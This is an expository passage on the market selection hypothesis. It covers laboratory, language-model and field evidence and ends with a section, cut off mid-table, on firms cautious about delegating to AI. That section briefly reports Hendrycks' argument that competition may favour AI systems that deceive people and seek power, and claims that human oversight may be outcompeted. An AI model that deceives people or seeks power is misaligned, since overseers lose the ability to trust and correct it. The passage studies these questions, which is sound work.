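| Work | What the shares count | Why inaccurate or losing types are still there |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | Wealth and consumption | Selection is slow, or their preferences favor them |
| Fedyk and colleagues | Wealth and consumption | They lose nearly everything within decades |
| Gârleanu and Panageas | Wealth and consumption | Newborns of every type have earnings (types differ in preferences only) |
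| Condie and Phillips | Wealth | Some heirs differ from their parents |
| Bouchaud and Farmer | Headcount for the true probability, wealth for the price | Newborns have random beliefs |
| Hirshleifer and colleagues | Headcount of followers | A mixture of styles spreads best |
| Han and colleagues | Headcount of converts | People talk about their gains |
| Zhang | Headcount or capital | Each type does better when rare |

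A group of traders can be large but hold little of the wealth. In the example with newborns of both types, half of all traders always think like Nora, but they typically have only about 23 percent of the wealth, and Dan's type has 4 percent. Inaccurate beliefs would be as common as ever in a survey of traders, even though prices had moved much closer to the truth than the survey results would suggest.

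The number of cautious investors can also fall without anyone losing money. A cautious investor who copies a bolder neighbor stops being cautious but keeps her savings. Zhang's equations represent this switch the same way as a bankruptcy that removes her from the market, although only the bankruptcy fits the market selection hypothesis.

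## Laboratory tests

In the laboratory, an experimenter can offer a new bet every minute or two, so selection that would take decades in a real market can happen in an afternoon. The experimenter also sets the true probabilities, and so knows exactly how wrong each trader is.

### Do people with wrong beliefs save more?

The most direct test of the hypothesis is Kendall and Oprea's *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?* (2018). Theory had already shown that inaccurate traders can survive if they keep more of their wealth in the market than accurate traders do, as Pia did when she expected her money to triple. But we have to observe people with wrong beliefs to learn whether they do this.

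The subjects divided their wealth between consumption and two securities, whose values depended on a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the usual form of this puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the others to show it's empty. The prize is now behind the contestant's door with probability 1/3 and behind the remaining door with probability 2/3, but most people feel sure the two are equally likely.

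In the main treatment, most subjects formed severely biased beliefs and consumed too much, while the minority with unbiased beliefs consumed close to the optimal amount. The inaccurate traders could have survived in the market by over-investing, but they under-invested. Kendall and Oprea conclude that this association between biased beliefs and overconsumption strongly supports the market selection hypothesis.

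A made-up example shows how much more an inaccurate trader would need to save. Suppose people bet on the two remaining doors in a market like Ada and Dan's. An inaccurate trader who thinks the doors are equally likely falls behind one who knows the odds by 0.057 per round in log wealth, nearly three times as much as Dan lost. If the accurate trader reinvests 90 percent of her wealth each round, he has to reinvest more than 95.2 percent to outlast her. If he reinvests only 85 percent, she becomes 99 times as rich as he is in about 40 rounds, compared with 81 rounds if they save equally.

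The association doesn't explain why the two mistakes go together, but the same skill may help people reason about probabilities and plan their spending. If so, the result should carry over to other markets where accuracy depends on careful reasoning. It's a weaker guide to markets where people are wrong because they are optimistic. Pia, for example, saved more because she overestimated the return on everything she saved, whereas the Monty Hall mistake is about which of two securities is more likely to pay.

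### When past profits decide who trades

Gladyrev, Powell and Shestakova (2014), in *The Effect of Financial Selection in Experimental Asset Markets*, studied how prices behave when past success determines who trades with whom. The six traders in each market started with 3 shares and 400 euro cents apiece and traded for 20 minutes. Every two minutes, each share paid a dividend of either 0 or 20 cents, with equal probability. A share's ten dividends gave it an expected value of 100 cents at the start, and this value fell by 10 cents after each payment. Markets of this kind often produce bubbles.

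In each of seven sessions in Vienna, six people traded together in three markets in a row. The experimenters then ranked them by earnings, adjusted for luck in the dividends. The top two, the middle two and the bottom two went into separate markets, each with four novices.

| Market | Average mispricing (first market = 100) |
|---|---|
| First | 100 |
| Second | 79 |
| Third | 73 |
| Fourth, with bottom earners | 132 |
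| Fourth, with middle earners | 49 |
| Fourth, with top earners | 102 |

Prices were closest to true value in the markets with middle earners. If profits identified the people who knew what a share was worth, prices should have been most accurate in the top earners' markets. The difference between the bottom and middle groups was statistically significant, but the difference between the middle and top groups was not. The decline over the first three markets was also not significant, although most earlier experiments had found that experience shrinks bubbles. Seven sessions are too few to settle either point.

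Gladyrev and colleagues trace the pattern to the traders' earlier experience. People with very high or very low earnings had usually traded in markets with larger bubbles, and people who had seen large bubbles tended to see large ones again. Past earnings did not explain the change in bubble size from the earlier markets to the fourth, but traders at both extremes of earnings traded more and held more of their wealth in shares, and they continued to do so in the fourth market.

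The experiment sorted traders but did not eliminate any. Everyone started the fourth market with the same 3 shares and 400 cents, so each past winner had no more money to move prices with than each novice, and the novices outnumbered the winners two to one. In Cootner's version of the hypothesis, by contrast, good forecasters improve prices because they have become rich. The rules also prohibited borrowing cash or shares, so a trader who thought the price was too high could do no more than sell her 3 shares. A trader could also make a large profit without knowing what a share was worth, by buying early in a bubble and selling before the crash.

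Some experiments remove participants who go bankrupt. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the value most, and inexperienced bidders lose money this way. *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects* gives two reasons why experienced bidders may do better. They may have learned, or the weaker bidders may have gone bankrupt and not returned for later sessions. Average results improve in both cases, but only the loss of bankrupt bidders is market selection.

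People can also withdraw before they lose anything. Enke, Graeber and Oprea studied this in betting markets, auctions and committees, where subjects could act on how much they trusted their own answers. Some errors shrank a great deal in the overall result because the people who made them were less confident and held back. Other errors didn't shrink, because the people who made them were as confident as those who answered correctly. This kind of withdrawal removes traders who doubt themselves, including accurate ones, so it reduces error only when the less confident traders are also more likely to be wrong.

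### Markets of language models

Since 2025, several experimenters have replaced human subjects with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people in 19 human markets. Every trader started with 4 shares and 100 units of cash, which earned 5 percent interest per round. A share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per round, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 after 30 rounds, so it was worth 14 throughout.

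In markets of 20 copies of one model, prices typically missed this value by 0.7 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 5.1 (GPT-3.5). The average price in the human markets typically missed it by about 21. The models came much closer to textbook behavior than people did, although some produced small bubbles.

The experimenters also ran three mixed markets, each with four copies of each of the six models. The best model finished with 690 units on average and the worst with 669. A trader who never traded would have expected about 674, because most of the final wealth came from interest. If their relative wealth kept diverging at this rate, the best model would need more than 4,000 rounds to become 99 times as rich as the worst. The experimenters measured prices, forecasts and profits over 30 rounds, not long-run survival.

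Newer models followed textbook theory less closely. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 of them in a nearly identical market lasting 20 rounds. Like many human traders, these models tended to sell shares that had gained value, keep those that had lost it, and expect recent price movements to continue. Instructions that discouraged such habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made bubbles larger. A model's trading record therefore depends partly on its instructions, so it is hard to call any model an accurate or inaccurate trader in general.

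### Profiting from other traders' mistakes

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, published in April 2026, recreated a market in which six participants only forecast prices. The price each period is

(average forecast for next period + 3) ÷ 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the asset's true value, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so a forecast far above the true value can still be nearly correct. Participants earn up to 1,300 points per period for accurate forecasts and none if they miss the price by 7 or more.

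Six copies of Google's Gemini-3-Flash forecast 60 in every period. Six copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B followed trends and produced a bubble in every run, with prices peaking at an average of about 15 times the true value. The experimenters then put one different model in a market with five copies of Qwen.

| Sixth participant | Its average points per period | Average for each Qwen copy | Sixth participant's share of all points |
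|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 13.6% |

Both newcomers began by forecasting 60, but stopped when the price moved away from it. GPT-5 Mini gradually switched to following the trend. Gemini inferred how the others made their forecasts, predicted those forecasts and based its own on them. It earned more than the Qwen copies, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. After a peak, the price took 5.9 periods to halve, compared with 8.6 in markets with Qwen alone.

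Gemini did well only after it stopped forecasting the true value. The market selection hypothesis assumes that the facts traders bet on don't depend on their beliefs, but here the price depended mostly on the forecasts themselves. Rewarding the more accurate forecaster therefore didn't bring the price closer to the true value of 60. A better forecasting rule also doesn't fully explain Gemini's success, because Gemini recognized the published experiment and sometimes referred to the price formula, which the instructions had left out.

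This experiment doesn't measure long-run survival either, because every participant kept a one-sixth weight in the price regardless of how many points it had earned. Even if weights had followed total earnings, Gemini wouldn't have taken over. Points add up from period to period and don't compound, so at these average rates its share would have stayed near 22 percent however long the market ran.

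Profit-seeking models can also fail to make trades that would benefit both sides. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave 11 buyers and 11 sellers different private values for a good, so that six trades at about $2 would capture all the possible gains. Human traders in the original 1962 experiment got close to this within five rounds. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept improving their offers by only a cent and averaged 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. They lost profits by holding out, but this didn't weaken them in the next round because no wealth carried over.

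### Experiments in which wealth carries over

A few experiments with language models let winners bet more in later rounds. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, the models bet into a common pool that the winners shared. Because everyone faced the same odds, the paper predicted in advance that the difference between two traders' wealth growth rates would equal the difference in how much useful information they had, and that wealth would concentrate on the best-informed trader. The prediction is about what traders know, so testing it doesn't show how a well-informed trader who reasons badly would do.

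*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gave ten models $100 each and let them bet on 50 questions in a row. When a model's confidence in its answer exceeded the market price, it bet a fraction of its wealth equal to the difference. At a price of 0.50, that is half the Kelly stake, so the models were cautious traders relative to their own beliefs.

The models tended to be right or wrong together. If each had been wrong independently 44 percent of the time, all ten would have been wrong on about one question in 3,700, but they were all wrong far more often than that. Selection can't correct an error that every trader shares, because there is no accurate trader to win the others' money.

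Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built bankruptcy into a problem-solving system. Language-model agents bid to carry out the next step of a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward. Agents that run out of money disappear, and altered versions of rich or bankrupt agents replace them. On a set of mathematics problems, the system raised accuracy from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent in the best run.

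Agents in this system also pay rent between tasks, so an agent that rarely acts eventually runs out of money, however good its judgment. It fails because of the rent rather than losses to bolder rivals, and without rent it could wait indefinitely. Raising the rent lowered the system's average accuracy on the mathematics problems.

Language models have also traded real money for longer than a laboratory session. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which copies of one model traded cryptocurrency tokens for 21 days. The median account kept about 49 percent of its value. Such losses are poor evidence about whose forecasts were wrong, because each trade cost 2.3 percent in fees, and an account that traded its whole balance about 30 times would lose about half its value to fees alone.

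### Short sessions, fixed saving and no wages

Luck can easily decide a short experiment. After 30 seasons of the weather market, there is a 29 percent chance that Dan is richer than Ada, and after 50 seasons the chance is still 23 percent. Experimenters can reduce this problem by choosing questions that people get badly wrong. Someone who makes the Monty Hall mistake has only about a one in six chance of being ahead after 30 rounds. But this means laboratories tend to study selection where it works fastest. An error as small as Nora's, which is half a percentage point, would be undetectable in any session of this length.

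In most of these markets, traders also cannot choose how much to save. The Vienna subjects and the models in the 30-round markets could not consume anything before the end, so the design made everyone equally patient and excluded the difference that most easily reverses the theorems. Kendall and Oprea let people choose their consumption, which makes their experiment more informative, but they could call a choice near-optimal only because the experiment defined an optimum. Outside the laboratory, patient and impatient investors may each be saving the amount that suits them.

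Laboratory traders usually have no outside income, so someone who loses everything in a session can't resume trading with next month's wages, as an investor with a salary can. Laboratory losses are also small. The exchange rate in the 30-round market was 200 units to the dollar, so a typical final portfolio was worth about $3.40.

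## Evidence from real markets

Outside the laboratory, brokers and exchanges have records on millions of people who trade with their own money. The market selection hypothesis requires that poor traders lose money, and that they then trade on a smaller scale or leave the market faster than new poor traders arrive. Field studies show clearly that poor traders lose money, but the evidence that they become rarer is much weaker.

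### How much individual traders lose

Brad Barber and Terrance Odean's best-known study, published in 2000, covers 66,465 households with accounts at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year, the average household earned 16.4 percent and the market returned 17.9 percent. At those rates, the busiest traders would almost double their money in six years but still lose share of total wealth. An investor who started with the same amount and held the market would end up about 40 percent richer than they did. If the gaps in returns never changed and nobody added or withdrew money, that investor would be 99 times as rich as the busiest traders after about 81 years, and 99 times as rich as the average household after about 360.

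Before trading costs, frequent and infrequent traders did about equally well. The households that traded most fell behind because their trades didn't earn enough to cover the costs, which Barber and Odean attribute to overconfidence. They later worked with Yi-Tsung Lee and Yu-Jane Liu to study every trade on the Taiwanese stock market from 1995 to 1999. They found that trading reduced the return of individual investors as a group by 3.8 percentage points a year.

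People who trade derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, do worse. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a study for the Indian securities regulator SEBI, collects results from other countries. Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti followed Brazilians who took up day trading in stock-index futures. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97 percent lost money and 1.1 percent earned more than the minimum wage. About three quarters of individual day traders in a similar South Korean market lost money after fees. European regulators found that 74 to 89 percent of retail accounts lose money on contracts for difference, which are leveraged bets on price changes.

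The largest records come from India. Patankar and Rath used data from 15 brokers that serve about 90 percent of the individuals trading equity derivatives there, or 7.86 million people in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. After costs, 87.7 percent of them lost money, compared with 90 to 92 percent in each of the previous four years. The group's net loss in fiscal 2026 was about 917 billion rupees, or 117,000 rupees per trader.

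Trading costs made up more than a quarter of that loss, but 82 percent of traders would have lost even without them. Before costs, one trader's loss in such a market is roughly another's gain. Across the whole market, individuals lost 722 billion rupees before costs in fiscal 2026. Firms trading with their own money made 445 billion, and ten of those firms took three quarters of it. Foreign investment funds made another 139 billion. The hypothesis predicts this movement of wealth from amateurs to specialists.

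Automated traders seem to have taken most of the profit, although Patankar and Rath count a trader as algorithmic if it placed even one order by algorithm during the year. Fewer than half of the firms trading with their own money met this test in fiscal 2026, but algorithmic firms made 99 percent of the category's profits over two years. Individuals who met the test lost money as a group. Some had no trading program and counted only because their broker's software closed their positions at the end of the day.

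### Who leaves

A poor trader who quits early keeps most of her money. Of the 10.6 million individuals who traded Indian equity derivatives in fiscal 2025, 43 percent did not trade in fiscal 2026. Some will probably return, since about 620,000 of the people who traded in fiscal 2026 had traded before but not in fiscal 2025.

SEBI published a second study in August 2026, on how individuals trade. Its figures imply that traders who had just lost money were only somewhat more likely to stop than those who had just won. Between 28 and 40 percent of the traders active in one quarter did not trade in the next, and 86 to 89 percent of those who stopped had just lost money, according to the SEBI press release reprinted in TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026). But losses were almost as common among all traders, at 84.6 percent of quarterly results, according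 to Outlook Money's detailed report on the study, *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose*. At the midpoints of SEBI's ranges, about 35 percent of traders who had just lost stopped trading, compared with about 28 percent of those who had just won.

The last loss before quitting was typically about as large, relative to gains, as other losses in this market, though Outlook Money also describes it as the biggest one. Among 1.62 million people who lost and then stopped, the median final loss was 2.2 times the trader's average profit in earlier winning quarters. In the market as a whole, the median losing quarter cost 10,525 rupees and the median winning quarter earned 4,366, a ratio of 2.4.

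The size of traders' gains or losses predicts who stays much better than whether they made or lost money. Among people who had made more than a million rupees over fiscal 2022 to 2024, 88 percent were still trading in the next two years, the same share as among those who had lost more than a million. The share was only 53 to 55 percent among people whose total gain or loss was below 100,000 rupees. In NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), a commentary from the training institute that SEBI founded, Rachana Baid argues that big losers stay because leaving would make the loss permanent. That may be so, but large gains and large losses both come from heavy trading, and heavy traders may simply be more committed to trading.

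Exit mostly removes small traders, whether they are good or bad. In fiscal 2026, the number of traders with a yearly turnover below 10,000 rupees fell by 37 percent, while the number with a turnover above 100 million rupees rose by about 3 percent. Traders with a turnover below 100,000 rupees lost an average of about 2,700 rupees each. Someone who quits after such a small loss keeps nearly all her wealth but no longer influences prices.

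### Quitting or learning

As in the auction experiments, average results can improve when the worst traders quit, even if no one learns. Amit Seru, Tyler Shumway and Noah Stoffman separated the two effects in a 2010 study of individual Finnish investors over nine years. Some investors became better at trading with experience, while others stopped after discovering that they were bad at it. The quitters accounted for a substantial part of the apparent improvement, so studies that leave them out overestimate how quickly investors learn.

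In India, experienced traders were about as likely to lose money as new ones in fiscal 2026 (87.7 percent versus 87.8 percent). The experienced traders lost more than twice as much per person because they traded more.

In SEBI's second study, 91 percent of people with one year of trading lost money, compared with 96.5 percent of those with four consecutive years and 95.3 percent of those with five. These figures are discouraging for anyone hoping to learn by trading, but they don't show that experience does harm. TradingQnA's *Win Rate, Capital, Experience*, a summary of the study on a traders' forum, describes the five-year figure as the share with a cumulative loss. If the other figures are cumulative too, they should rise with time even for traders who neither improve nor get worse, just as Dan becomes more likely to be behind Ada the longer they trade.

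Isolating the effect of experience requires assigning it at random. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, did this with 60 people at a sports card show near Chicago, none of whom normally traded. Each received one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and could swap it for the other. About half should have received the item they liked less and wanted to swap, but only 7 of the 60 swapped. Economists call this reluctance to part with what one already owns the endowment effect.

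List then gave half the subjects about $25 worth of cards and a lottery ticket for every trade they made at the show. He repeated this in December and retested everyone in December and February, with new items each time.

| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given trading experience | 10% | 34.5% | 55.2% |
| Not given experience | 13.3% | 10.7% | 20.7% |

Only two people dropped out for good, so departures can't explain the change. List suggests that the experienced group may have felt he wanted them to trade, since he had paid them to do so for months. He also suggests that some of the difference may be chance, since each group had about 30 people.

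Even at face value, the result concerns willingness to trade, not forecasting or profit. In a card market, people who rarely swap miss out on things they would prefer. In the American and Indian records, the people who trade most do worst. Experience that makes people more willing to trade could therefore help them in one market and hurt them in another.

### New traders and new money

India also has the best figures on replacement. In the table, traders who "left" traded in the previous fiscal year but not in the one shown. The first three columns are in millions.

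| Fiscal year | Individual traders | First-time traders | Left | Share who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 90.2% |
| 2023 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 91.5% |
| 2024 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 91.1% |
| 2025 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 90.9% |
| 2026 | 8.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 87.7% |

In the theoretical example with newborn traders, 2 percent of the population was new each year, and that was enough to keep the inaccurate type from vanishing. In India, 45 percent of the traders in fiscal 2024 were new. Traders who lost money left in growing numbers, but for years even more people arrived, and about nine in ten of the newcomers lost money too.

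Individuals lost about 3.85 trillion rupees on derivatives over these five years, mostly on index options. Yet their share of turnover in index options rose from 33 percent in mid-2021 to 38 percent in early 2026, while their share in single-stock futures fell from 21 to 13 percent. Turnover is only a rough measure of influence on prices, but a group being driven out of the market would not normally gain share in the product where it loses the most.

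Fiscal 2026 was the first year in which more people left than arrived. This may not be the result of selection, because the rules had changed. SEBI had restricted weekly contracts and raised the minimum contract size in November 2024, a month after the government increased the tax on trades. Participation had begun to fall before that, and Patankar and Rath don't claim to know the cause.

Losing traders also replace the money they lose. About three quarters of the traders for whom SEBI has income data declared less than 500,000 rupees a year. This group's average loss in fiscal 2026 works out at roughly 80,000 rupees, which is at least 16 percent of its average declared income. A trader with a salary can cover a loss of that size, though painfully, and can trade again the following year.

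According to NISM, the second study found that the median option buyer's return on capital in fiscal 2026 was −114 percent, which is hard to explain in any other way. In the models, nobody can lose more than she has. These traders could lose more than their measured capital because the study counted only the largest margin deposit they had made during the year, and they could add money as they lost it. TradingQnA warns that this measure may miss part of the capital at risk, so the true figure could be less extreme. A trader who keeps topping up her account does not compound her losses as Dan does. Her trading shrinks only when her income falls or she loses interest.

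### Big traders in a prediction market

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, so its prices can be read as probabilities and checked against results. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (October 2026), Crane and Strumpf analyzed trades made on the American exchange Kalshi during the month before the 2024 presidential election.

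| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of dollars traded | Profit per dollar traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The most active group was the only one to make money. Anyone with more than 5,000 trades in a month was probably watching the market constantly or using a program, but the data don't show which accounts were automated.

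In Crane and Strumpf's model, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars each trader commits. The weather market's price rule is the same, except that it weights beliefs by wealth. The price can therefore be right when the average trader is wrong, if the traders with most of the money are right or their errors cancel out.

The researchers couldn't observe beliefs, so they tested whether people's politics influenced their bets. They treated each trader as part Republican and part Democrat, in proportion to the vote in her home zip code. When every trader counted equally, the share of money bet on Republican victories was 8 percentage points higher for Republicans, by this measure, than for Democrats. When traders were weighted by dollars, the difference was 0.6 points. Among people with more than 100 trades, there was no difference.

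The result depends somewhat on what we count. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of all dollars traded, but for only about 63 percent of the money spent buying contracts tied to one party. The rest of that money came from casual traders, whose bets did reflect their politics. The overall lean was similar by either measure, as bets on Republican victories made up about 58 percent of the average trader's money and about 60 percent of all the money.

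Prices were accurate in the contests that attracted a lot of money. Kalshi's forecasts for the presidential race had an average squared error of 0.185, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for three leading polling models. In 24 races for the House of Representatives, where traders spent only $236,000 in total, FiveThirtyEight's polling model was more accurate than the market.

PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, had an error of 0.219 for the presidential race. Crane and Strumpf think the cap explains the error, because it stops well-informed traders from outweighing everyone else. Such a cap would also stop market selection from improving prices, since a trader who has won a fortune can't bet more than a beginner. But PredictIt also charges higher fees and has different customers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

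This evidence doesn't show that the big traders became big by forecasting well. Kalshi's election market was only a month old, so they must have brought most of their money with them. Cootner's version of the hypothesis requires good forecasters to earn their influence, but these traders' influence came mostly from outside money. So did that of a single trader on the rival exchange Polymarket, who reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Donald Trump that autumn. Trump's price averaged 2.4 points higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of this gap the trader caused, and they have no comparable data on who else traded or profited on Polymarket.

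The big traders on Kalshi may not have owed their profits to better forecasts either. Among people with more than 100 trades, most of the money came from those who bet on both sides of the presidential race. The contracts they bought cost 51.4 cents on average and won 50.7 percent of the time, so the contracts were not underpriced. Any profit they made probably came from buying and selling at slightly better prices than other people. A market can reward that skill for years without moving wealth to the traders with the most accurate beliefs.

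A group can also make a profit when most of its members don't. Only about 30 percent of people with more than 100 trades finished ahead, compared with about half of those with 2 to 10 trades, many of whom had backed the winner. The casual traders would rank first by the share who finished ahead, although as a group they lost almost 10 cents per dollar traded.

### Luck and unseen wealth

Crane and Strumpf's data cover a single election, so everyone who bet heavily on Trump looks skilled. The active traders who bet mainly on one side won 59.6 percent of the time at prices that implied 51 percent. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that we can't tell from one result whether these traders were better informed.

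Even a long record may not show whether an investor is skilled. Suppose an investor's skill lets her beat the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. She needs about 100 years of data before her average margin over the market is two standard errors above zero. Researchers can measure the average result of a large group much sooner, but they still can't tell which members are skilled.

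The Indian data do show signs of lasting differences in ability. Traders who had made more than a million rupees in fiscal 2022 to 2024 and kept trading had a 48 percent chance of making a profit over the next two years, compared with 4.7 percent for those who had lost more than a million. Of the people who traded in all five years, 0.5 percent made money every year. If everyone had the same chance of a profit in a given year, and each year were independent of the last, fewer than one in 100,000 would have profited in all five.

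Some of these winners may just be using a strategy that usually wins. A person who sells options collects a small payment each time and occasionally has to pay out a large sum. In SEBI's sample, about 44 percent of those who mainly sold options lost money in fiscal 2026, compared with about 90 percent of those who only bought them. But the sellers who lost money lost 5.2 million rupees on average, 40 times as much as the buyers who lost money. A seller who has made money for five years may just not have had a large loss yet. The sample included few sellers, so these figures are rough.

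The larger problem is that the theorems are about a trader's total wealth, which hardly anyone observes. Barber and Odean saw accounts at one broker. SEBI can see people's shares and funds but not their bank deposits, homes, debts or spending. People who had lost more than 10 million rupees on derivatives had a median shareholding of 138 rupees in 2026. Some of them may be ruined, while others may own a business and be able to afford the loss. Market selection has eliminated only the first group, and the records don't show who is in it.

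These exchange records also don't show what happens to the most cautious people, who never open a trading account or close it after one small loss. To learn whether caution reduced their wealth or only their share of total wealth, we would need to know what they did with their money instead.

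## Whether the results apply to people and firms cautious about delegating to AI

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence argue that if companies earn more by handing decisions to AI, those that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't, whether or not their caution was wise. This argument resembles the market selection hypothesis. The theorems about traders can't settle whether it is correct, because running a firm differs from betting on the weather, but they show which conditions matter.

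### The displacement claim

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by people who don't. They expect AI systems to make faster and better decisions than managers about investment, supplies and market trends. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage and might not survive. AI is also much easier to scale up than a human workforce. And once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to invest in the skills to do it, which makes caution harder later.

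Oversight may also get harder as AI gets better. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable.

Dan Hendrycks reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from the theory of natural selection. AI systems differ from one another, some spread more than others, and new systems inherit features of old ones, which is all that natural selection requires. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies give up control to AI, and also to favor AI systems that deceive people and seek power. These claims are separate, because careful firms could lose to firms that use perfectly obedient AI, and selfish AI could spread among firms that are all equally careful.

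Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence over an economy that may still make them richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may struggle to meet basic needs. This is close to the difference between a trader's share of total wealth shrinking and the trader's own wealth shrinking.

### How a firm differs from a trader

| | Traders in the elimination theorems | Firms deciding what to delegate |
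|---|---|---|
| What they risk | Wealth, on events they can't influence | Money, customers and lawsuits, on projects they run themselves |
| Rivals' losses | One trader's loss is another's gain | Rivals may win the customers, or everyone may lose |
| Reinvestment | Wealth can always go into new bets | Growth slows when a firm runs out of new customers |
| Outside funding | None | Investors or governments may rescue a firm |
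| Entry | None | New firms arrive and copy successful ones |
| Speed | Depends on the size of the error and the number of bets | Depends on the cost of oversight and the frequency of accidents |
| Cost of caution | Slower growth, or none | Slower growth or outright losses, but perhaps a lower risk of ruin |

The best argument for the displacement claim is that a firm, unlike a trader, can lose all its money without gambling. Suppose a firm with human oversight spends 100 on each unit it sells, while rivals that delegate to AI spend 80. If competition brings the price down to 90, the careful firm loses 10 on every sale and will run out of money, even though it has made no mistake about the future. Iris, who staked half the Kelly amount, could always have kept her money by not betting, but a firm that stops selling still has to pay its staff and rent.

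A careful firm is safer if it sells something its competitors don't. In the 2002 model by Blume and Easley, the market can't drive out a firm that is the only producer of a good, because the price of the good rises as the firm shrinks. For example, if enough patients insist on a human doctor, a clinic that employs human doctors can charge more as such clinics become rare. A firm doesn't get this protection if its customers can't tell, or don't care, how it makes its decisions.

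If careful firms disappeared, that wouldn't prove delegating was more efficient. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, customers want two goods in nearly fixed proportions, and two inefficient firms supply both. A newcomer with a better technology loses all its capital, even if it starts with a third of the total, because its own output and its rivals' keep moving prices against it.

*The AI Layoff Trap* describes how all firms can lose by replacing workers with AI. A firm that does this saves the workers' wages, but those workers then spend less, and much of the lost spending would have gone to other firms. Each firm's choice is rational, but together the firms reduce the demand they all need. By the same reasoning, a firm that keeps its workers pays their full wages while its rivals get most of the resulting sales. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

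### Reserves, rescues and copies

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, give a reason to expect some cautious firms to last, since their profit maximizers always fail in the end. They also give a formula for a firm that pays its owners a constant amount, *w*, each year. If it earns *m* a year on average with a variance of *s*, and starts with a reserve of *y*, its chance of never failing is

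1 − *e*^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*)

as long as *m* is greater than *w*. Otherwise it is certain to fail.

Suppose a firm delegates freely to AI, earns 10 a year on average with a standard deviation of 20, pays its owners 5 a year and starts with a reserve of 50. Its chance of lasting forever is 71 percent. If human review costs 3 a year but halves the standard deviation, the chance rises to 86 percent, although the firm's reserve grows more slowly. If review costs 4 a year, the chance is 63 percent, which is lower than without review. At a cost of 5, the firm is sure to fail unless it pays its owners less.

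In this example, profits add up from year to year and don't compound. A cautious firm can therefore be more likely to survive and still end up smaller than a lucky rival.

Dutta and Radner extend their result to an economy that new firms keep entering. If some of the new firms in each period have a chance of lasting forever, the long-lived firms accumulate while the profit maximizers enter and exit. Eventually, almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximizers. The result concerns only the number of firms, so a few large profit maximizers could still do much of the business.

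A cautious firm also has to find investors. Dutta and Radner show that it can if it is productive enough to pay the market return without maximizing profit. The exception is a market where anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would then fund only that firm and its copies. Copying a factory takes years, but copying a company that consists mostly of software might take days. Automation could therefore bring some industries closer to this exception, the only case in which Dutta and Radner think the selection argument works.

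Refinancing and takeovers can also change which firms survive. Investors may refinance a profit maximizer every time it fails, although Dutta and Radner expect them to stop if each rescue costs more than the last. A cautious firm with a large reserve may attract a takeover and disappear while still solvent.

Outside investors can also keep unprofitable firms in business. Blume and Easley added a capital market to their model and found that these firms can last indefinitely if some investors overestimate them, because those investors don't necessarily lose their wealth. Such investors could support an overcautious firm or a reckless one.

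### A reckless firm and a cautious one

Suppose a reckless firm gives AI control of most of its business and grows by 20 percent a year. Each year it also has a 5 percent chance of an accident that destroys 90 percent of it. A cautious firm grows by 8 percent a year and has no accidents. The reckless firm's average return is 14.5 percent, but its log growth is only

0.95 × ln 1.2 + 0.05 × ln 0.1 = 0.058

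per year, compared with ln 1.08, or 0.077, for the cautious firm. If each firm lives off its own earnings, the cautious one will eventually be far larger. But if the chance of an accident were below about 4.2 percent, the reckless firm would win instead.

Suppose there are 1,000 firms of each kind, all the same size at the start. What happens to the reckless group depends on whether its firms have accidents independently or all together. They might have them together if all the firms relied on the same AI model and it had a serious flaw.

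| Years | Chance that a given reckless firm is larger than a cautious one | Reckless group's typical share, if accidents are separate |
|---|---|---|
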